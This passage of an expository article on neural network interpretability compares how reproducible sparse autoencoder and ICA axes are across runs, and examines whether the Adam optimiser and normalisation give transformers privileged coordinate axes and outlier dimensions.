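| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The older ReLU design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. JumpReLU, however, explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active atoms and has more stable atoms, though its codes are slightly longer. Within TopK, allowing more active atoms makes the dictionary less stable, which fits the theory that short codes are easier to identify.

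Other proposals restrict the training. One puts the atoms in a fixed order so that the first ones must reconstruct as much as possible. Another, designed for vision models, ties the atoms to typical examples in the data, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get it to reconstruct text activations competitively. They also tried giving more weight to directions with little variance, which made the atoms more stable but greatly reduced the variance explained.

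The paper's most successful approach combined runs. It pooled the atoms of many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 atoms that returned most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary had far fewer unstable atoms than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance, but building it requires training several autoencoders first. The final training also made some atoms less reproducible again, so directions that rarely return may still help with reconstruction.

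Training on more data also makes atoms more likely to match. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 with a reference trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the share of matching atoms rose from 2 to 29 percent for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, and from 28 to 47 percent for ReLU. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, so a dictionary can appear fully trained by the usual measures while its atoms are still changing.

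### Comparing the overlaps fairly

These studies changed different things between runs and had different rules for a match, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a more reliable method.

| Study | What differed | Number of axes | Rule for a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, English | Random start of ICA | 300 | Cluster score above 0.8 | 39% |
| Li and colleagues, three languages | Language | 118 each | Significant similarity | 34% |
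| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia | Random start of autoencoder | 32,768 | Same partner, two cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama | Random start of autoencoder | About 131,000 | Same partner, two cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Random start of autoencoder | 16,384 | One cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% on average |

The matching rule can greatly change how many atoms count as recurring. With 5 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found that matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67 percent of BatchTopK atoms, but only 2 percent also had both cosines above 0.7. Agreement on the partner alone is weak evidence that two atoms represent the same thing. In one ReLU pair with a cosine of around 0.5, one atom responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

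Requiring each atom to have its own partner seems to matter less. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results with one-to-one matching as with taking the closest atom, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. The gap between 42 and 75 percent must therefore have other causes, such as the requirement on encoder directions, the model and layer, or the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, even though they offer each atom more possible partners.

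Shared starting values can also inflate the overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned that the autoencoders in a widely used collection for Gemma 2 all had the same seed, so agreement between their dictionaries may be partly due to the seed. Shared starting values may also have inflated the overlap in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. In two of their three example pairs, the matching atoms had the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values.

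Both approaches have been tested by rerunning the method on fixed vectors, and ICA did no better than sparse coding. ICA reliably found 118 axes for English words, while about 8,550 of the GPT-2 atoms returned in nearly every run. The data and criteria differ too much for a precise comparison, but a large dictionary can have many unstable atoms and still contain more reproducible axes than a rotation can produce. Rotation has better evidence on the harder test of changing the language, which none of these studies tried with sparse dictionaries for word embeddings. The overlap that Arora and colleagues found was only between different random starts on the same word vectors.

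To compare the approaches, one could train several embeddings on different samples of text and apply PCA, varimax, ICA and sparse coding to each. One could then match axes between embeddings by correlating the same words' values on them. This works even if the embeddings have different coordinates, so the same matching rule would work for all four methods. Running each method several times on every embedding would then show how much of the variation in the axes comes from the method and how much from the text.

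## Whether a network has preferred axes of its own

Varimax, ICA and sparse coding compute their axes from the arrangement of the vectors, so rotating an embedding beforehand would only rotate their best axes with it. A readable or recurring axis found this way is therefore evidence about the data, but it does not show whether the model's own coordinates differ from any other set of directions.

The coordinate axes can become preferred in two ways. Some part of the model may act on each coordinate separately, so that rotating the representation changes the output. Or the representation may be rotatable in the finished model without changing the output, but training depended on the coordinates and left structure aligned with them.

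### Optimisers that scale each coordinate

Gradient descent, the simplest training method, changes each number in proportion to the gradient of the error. If we rotate all the vectors before training, the gradients rotate too, so training follows a rotated copy of the same path.

Adam instead changes each coordinate by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where *m* is a running average of the coordinate's gradient, *v* is a running average of its square, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives coordinates with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. On the first step, every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by about η.

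If the gradient is (1, 0.1), gradient descent takes the step (1, 0.1) and Adam's first step is (1, 1), leaving out the sign and the learning rate. Rotating the whole problem by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0.64, 0.78). Adam's first step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Adam therefore moves in a different direction, although the problem is the same.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies models whose error depends on two tables only through their product, as it does for word and context vectors. Let G be the gradient of one table, with one row per word. Singh shows that an update based only on the current gradient respects rotation exactly when it has the form

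Δ = H(GGᵀ) G

where H is a matrix computed from GGᵀ. A rotation Q turns G into GQ, but GQQᵀGᵀ is still GGᵀ, so H stays the same and the whole update rotates. Multiplying by H on the left can rescale whole rows. An optimiser can therefore give rare words larger steps than common ones, as long as it scales all the coordinates of a word equally. Adam doesn't, and neither do RMSProp and Adafactor, two related methods. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but other rotations do.

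Singh tested the effect by recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements, a problem with many exact solutions. Adam's average error was 0.570, compared with 0.201 for a version that divides every coordinate by the same number and 0.461 for one that shares the number only within each row. The row-sharing version works the same way after a rotation, so Singh attributes about 30 percent of the gap to Adam's dependence on coordinates and the rest to its uneven step sizes.

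The same freedom exists inside a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Its attention heads weight earlier tokens using dot products between two sets of vectors, *queries* and *keys*, and rotating both sets together leaves those products unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. The two stayed the same up to rounding error when trained with gradient descent, but diverged at the first step when trained with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 percent.

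These experiments show that the choice of coordinates affects which solution Adam finds, but not that the coordinates line up with features or are interpretable.

### Skip-gram and GloVe

The original word2vec program trains skip-gram by plain gradient descent on one example at a time, with a learning rate that falls during training. Each update adds a multiple of the context vector to the word vector, and the same multiple of the word vector to the context vector. This multiple depends on the two vectors only through their dot product, so rotating all the starting vectors together rotates the trained vectors in the same way. If the starting vectors are also equally likely to point in any direction, as with random Gaussian numbers, every orientation of the trained embeddings is equally likely.

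Word2vec's starting vectors come close to this. The program draws each starting value uniformly from between −0.5/300 and 0.5/300 for a 300-dimensional embedding, so the vectors fill a small cube, which has a definite orientation. But no value starts above 0.0017, and the direction in which a large group of words grows depends on a sum over many starting vectors, which is nearly Gaussian. The cube's orientation therefore probably has almost no effect on the trained embedding.

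Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe with AdaGrad, which divides each coordinate's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. AdaGrad isn't among Singh's nine optimisers, but like Adam it squares each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. GloVe's axes could therefore differ slightly from other directions, even though rotating all its vectors together doesn't change its objective.

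The effect is probably small, because the nearly normal values on GloVe's axes are what we would expect of random directions.

### Where a transformer fixes its axes

A transformer has layers of *neurons*, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU to the result. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons form a privileged basis regardless of which optimiser is used.

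The residual stream, however, can be rotated without changing the network's output if we rotate the matrices through which each layer reads and writes it to match. Only the normalisation before each layer can prevent this. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Subtracting the average singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and the learned numbers single out the coordinate axes. RMSNorm, a simpler version, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. If it then multiplies all coordinates by one shared number, rotating the vector before or after normalisation gives the same result.

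Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate, even though in principle the residual stream's coordinates should have no special meaning. If the model stored its features in random directions, a large feature would be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

### The experiments of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had absolute values above 6, Dettmers' threshold for an outlier.

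They also used a measure that needs no threshold, the kurtosis of a single token's coordinates, averaged over many tokens. ICA instead uses the kurtosis of one axis over many words. In a high-dimensional space, the coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a Gaussian, so a sum of features in random directions should also have Gaussian coordinates, with a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis was far above 3 on the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary, because features with Gaussian strengths could also produce it.

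This measure is closely related to quartimax. For a vector with D coordinates that average about zero, the kurtosis is

D Σ xⱼ⁴ / (Σ xⱼ²)²

Rotation can't change the denominator of the kurtosis, and quartimax chooses the rotation that maximises the sum of fourth powers over all the vectors. A search for readable axes can therefore raise the kurtosis in any representation with enough structure. The transformer's high kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis only because nobody searched for the axes used to measure it.

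Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one by one:

- **Normalisation.** They replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm and a single shared scale. The model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.
- **Rounding when the model runs.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model changed its error by less than training with a different random seed did.
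- **Rounding during training.** They trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

In the first rotated model, every layer used the same rotation, so all the layers still used one set of coordinates. The outliers reappeared in those coordinates but not in the stream's. In the second, every layer had its own rotation, and only slight outliers remained. Strong outliers therefore seem to form only when many layers use the same coordinates.

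Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on coordinates. They reached this explanation by elimination and said that an unidentified mechanism could still be involved.

### Changing the optimiser

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model of children's stories without Adam. They instead used gradient descent with momentum, which averages past gradients but doesn't scale coordinates separately. This method needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same error.

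Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a similar comparison with GPT-2 models and also confirmed that outliers survive a single-scale normalisation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried Muon on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Muon is an optimiser that replaces a gradient matrix UΣVᵀ with roughly UVᵀ. It works the same way however the axes are rotated, and it trained almost as fast as Adam.

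The table gives excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3 and is zero for a Gaussian. The studies differ in size and measurement, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Caples and Neuhaus | Adam | over 100 |
| Caples and Neuhaus | Gradient descent with momentum | about 0 |
| Kaul and colleagues | Adam | 137 |
| Kaul and colleagues | RMSProp | 67 |
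| Kaul and colleagues | Gradient descent | about 0 |
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Adam | 1,819 |
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Muon alone | 1,575 |
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Muon with two further changes | 0.04 |

The first two studies are strong evidence that Adam's scaling causes the alignment, at least in small models. Kaul and colleagues add a neater test with OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's scaling. Together with a change to attention, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss in performance. A model can therefore be free of outliers even if the optimiser scales each coordinate separately, as long as those aren't the coordinates the model uses.

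Switching to Muon barely lowered the kurtosis, which complicates this account. This may be partly because Park, Lee and colleagues still trained the embedding tables with Adam, as is usual with Muon. But a run that also used Muon for the embeddings still had an excess kurtosis of 361. The outliers disappeared only when the researchers also gave the normalisation a single scale and added a learned matrix next to each embedding table to spread large values over the coordinates. Adam is thus enough to cause preferred axes, but it is probably not the only cause.

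Results on older models may need rechecking as optimisers change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose developers have adopted Muon. Using Muon only for fine-tuning gives a weaker test, because earlier training has already set the model's coordinates. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared fine-tuning with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and tied on the other two.

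Elhage and colleagues' rotated models learned as well as the original, but Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers worse after random rotations of the parameter space. These findings are compatible because Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream. Adam may benefit from the coordinates of other weights but not from those of the stream.

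### Outlier dimensions

The large coordinates can be very important to a model. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few of them disrupted BERT-family models, although this changed less than 0.0001 percent of the parameters. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) counts a dimension as an outlier only if disabling it reduces accuracy at least five times as much as disabling other dimensions.

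Newer models have two kinds of outliers. *Massive activations* are hundreds or thousands of times the typical value and occur mostly at one token, often the first in the text. *Residual sinks* are coordinates with large values at nearly every token. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both in the language model Qwen3-235B. Its coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also large at most other tokens.

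*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest such coordinate held about 9 percent of the variance on average, with a range of 1 to 17 percent across models. If the variance were spread equally over 4,096 coordinates, each would hold 0.02 percent. Variance can understate an outlier's size, because a coordinate with the same large value at every token has no variance.

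Large models don't always have outliers. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) found none in models with 6 billion parameters using Dettmers' stricter definition, which requires the same coordinate to be large across many layers and tokens.

### A side effect or a useful part

Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers have a function. By adjusting one large coordinate, the model can control the strength of all the others. Suppose a vector has 99 coordinates at 1 and one at 30. Its root mean square is 3.16, so RMSNorm shrinks the 99 ordinary values to 0.32. Without the outlier, they would stay at 1.

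The learned scales fit this explanation. In one model, the coordinate with the residual sink had a scale as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. The outlier therefore affects the normalisation but contributes almost nothing afterwards. It is large whatever the text is about, so a reader can learn very little about the text from its value.

To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately lowered the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73, but the final error rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Capping activations at 100 made training fail. They then added learned gates, which let a model rescale its values directly, after each normalisation. In a model that already had gates in its attention layers, this lowered the largest activation from about 2,800 to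 430 and slightly reduced the error. These reductions in the largest activation occurred with Adam, so the optimiser alone doesn't determine how large the outliers get.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also supports a functional explanation. Its models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared there.

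Qiu and colleagues explain why a model needs a large component, but not why that component lies along a coordinate axis. RMSNorm depends only on length, so a large component in any direction would shrink the others just as well. The optimiser helps explain the alignment with an axis. A large component can occur without this alignment. In the first rotated model of Elhage and colleagues, it was still present but no longer lay on an axis of the residual stream.

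For the same reason, the low kurtosis of models trained by gradient descent doesn't show that they lack large components. A component of size 100 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates adds only about 1.6 to each. Finding it requires a measure that doesn't depend on the coordinates, such as the largest singular value of a matrix of activations.

### Rotation for compression

Spreading out a large component is also useful for compressing models. *Quantisation* stores each number in a few bits, so it can take only a few evenly spaced values (16 for four bits). If one coordinate of a vector is 100 and the others are around 1, the 16 values have to cover the range from −100 to 100. They are then about 13 apart, so all the other coordinates round to the same value.

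If the vector has 4,096 coordinates and we rotate it so that the large component is spread evenly, that component contributes only 1.6 to each coordinate. By a rough calculation, the largest coordinate is then about 5, so the 16 values are about 0.7 apart, which preserves far more information.

Before rounding, the rotation doesn't change what the model computes. If a layer multiplies the vector *x* by a matrix W, we replace *x* by xR and W by RᵀW:

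(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

We also rotate every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If RMSNorm has a separate scale for each coordinate, we first move those scales into the next matrix. Then only the rounding depends on the rotation.

Varimax and quartimax do the opposite, concentrating each word's values on a few coordinates, so an orientation that suits one purpose is bad for the other.

Park, Lee and colleagues prefer to prevent outliers during training. With 4-bit quantisation, their model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

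### Neurons, directions and subspaces

The outlier dimensions show that a preferred axis can be uninterpretable. The model treats coordinate 1423, for example, very differently from a random direction, but it doesn't correspond to a concept such as animals or sentiment. Conversely, people can interpret many of the independent components of a skip-gram embedding, although nothing in training favoured any orientation.

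An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the residual stream has coordinates, so it isn't a basis, and no rotation of the stream can turn all the atoms into coordinate axes. The hidden layer of a sparse autoencoder does have a privileged basis, because it applies ReLU to each unit separately. But that basis comes from the autoencoder's design, and the hidden layer would have it even if the language model's coordinates were arbitrary.

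Researchers disagree about which units a network uses. The architecture provides one argument for single neurons. A network can apply a threshold to one feature without affecting others only if that feature has its own neuron, which creates pressure during training to align features with neurons. This argument doesn't extend to the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues see little reason to expect features to line up with the coordinates. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) cites some studies that found neurons for single ideas and others that found no alignment, but describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency towards alignment.

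Others treat directions, rather than single neurons, as the units. Klindt and colleagues describe a theorem that, under certain conditions, a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the hidden features behind them up to a linear transformation. The task then does not determine which axes the features lie along. In a vision model, they found that adding the representations of an elephant and a pink ball gave approximately the representation of a picture with both. They also report earlier work in which linear combinations of neurons were more interpretable on average than single neurons.

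Features can add up correctly without each being a single line. Suppose a model places the twelve months at equal steps around a circle, with January next to December. Describing a month's position takes two axes. Two months can have the same value on any one axis, as February and December do if January is at the end of the axis. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, and quartimax scores every orientation of the circle equally. A dictionary with twelve atoms would give each month its own axis, but the order of the months would then appear only in the angles between the atoms.

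The natural unit for such a feature is the plane, or the circle within it. Gerasimov and colleagues found something related in their artificial data, where autoencoders repeatedly recovered the same plane but different atoms within it. A vector's length, which RMSNorm uses, is another quantity that no single axis captures.

### Interventions that would separate these views

One could adapt Singh's method of training pairs to word embeddings by training GloVe twice on the same text in the same order, with the second run's initial vectors a rotated copy of the first's. If the coordinates don't matter, the second table will be a rotated copy of the first. If AdaGrad tends to align meanings with the coordinates, both tables will have more readable axes than their own randomly rotated copies. The tables could also differ by more than a rotation without either having readable axes, which would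 mean that the optimiser affects the solution but doesn't align it with anything people recognise.

One could compare interventions of the same size in a transformer on a neuron, on a direction found by ICA or a sparse autoencoder, and on a random direction. If neurons are the units, changing one should alter a single behaviour and leave others alone more reliably than changing a direction that mixes several neurons. A large effect isn't enough evidence by itself, since disabling an outlier dimension has a large effect on nearly everything.

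To test whether the model represents months on a circle, one could rotate the representation of *January* by 30 degrees within the plane and check whether the model continues as if the text had contained *February*. Moving the representation along a straight line would soon take it off the circle. If rotation works for every month but straight-line movement works only for small steps, the model uses the plane as a whole, and naming its two axes separately would be a mistake.
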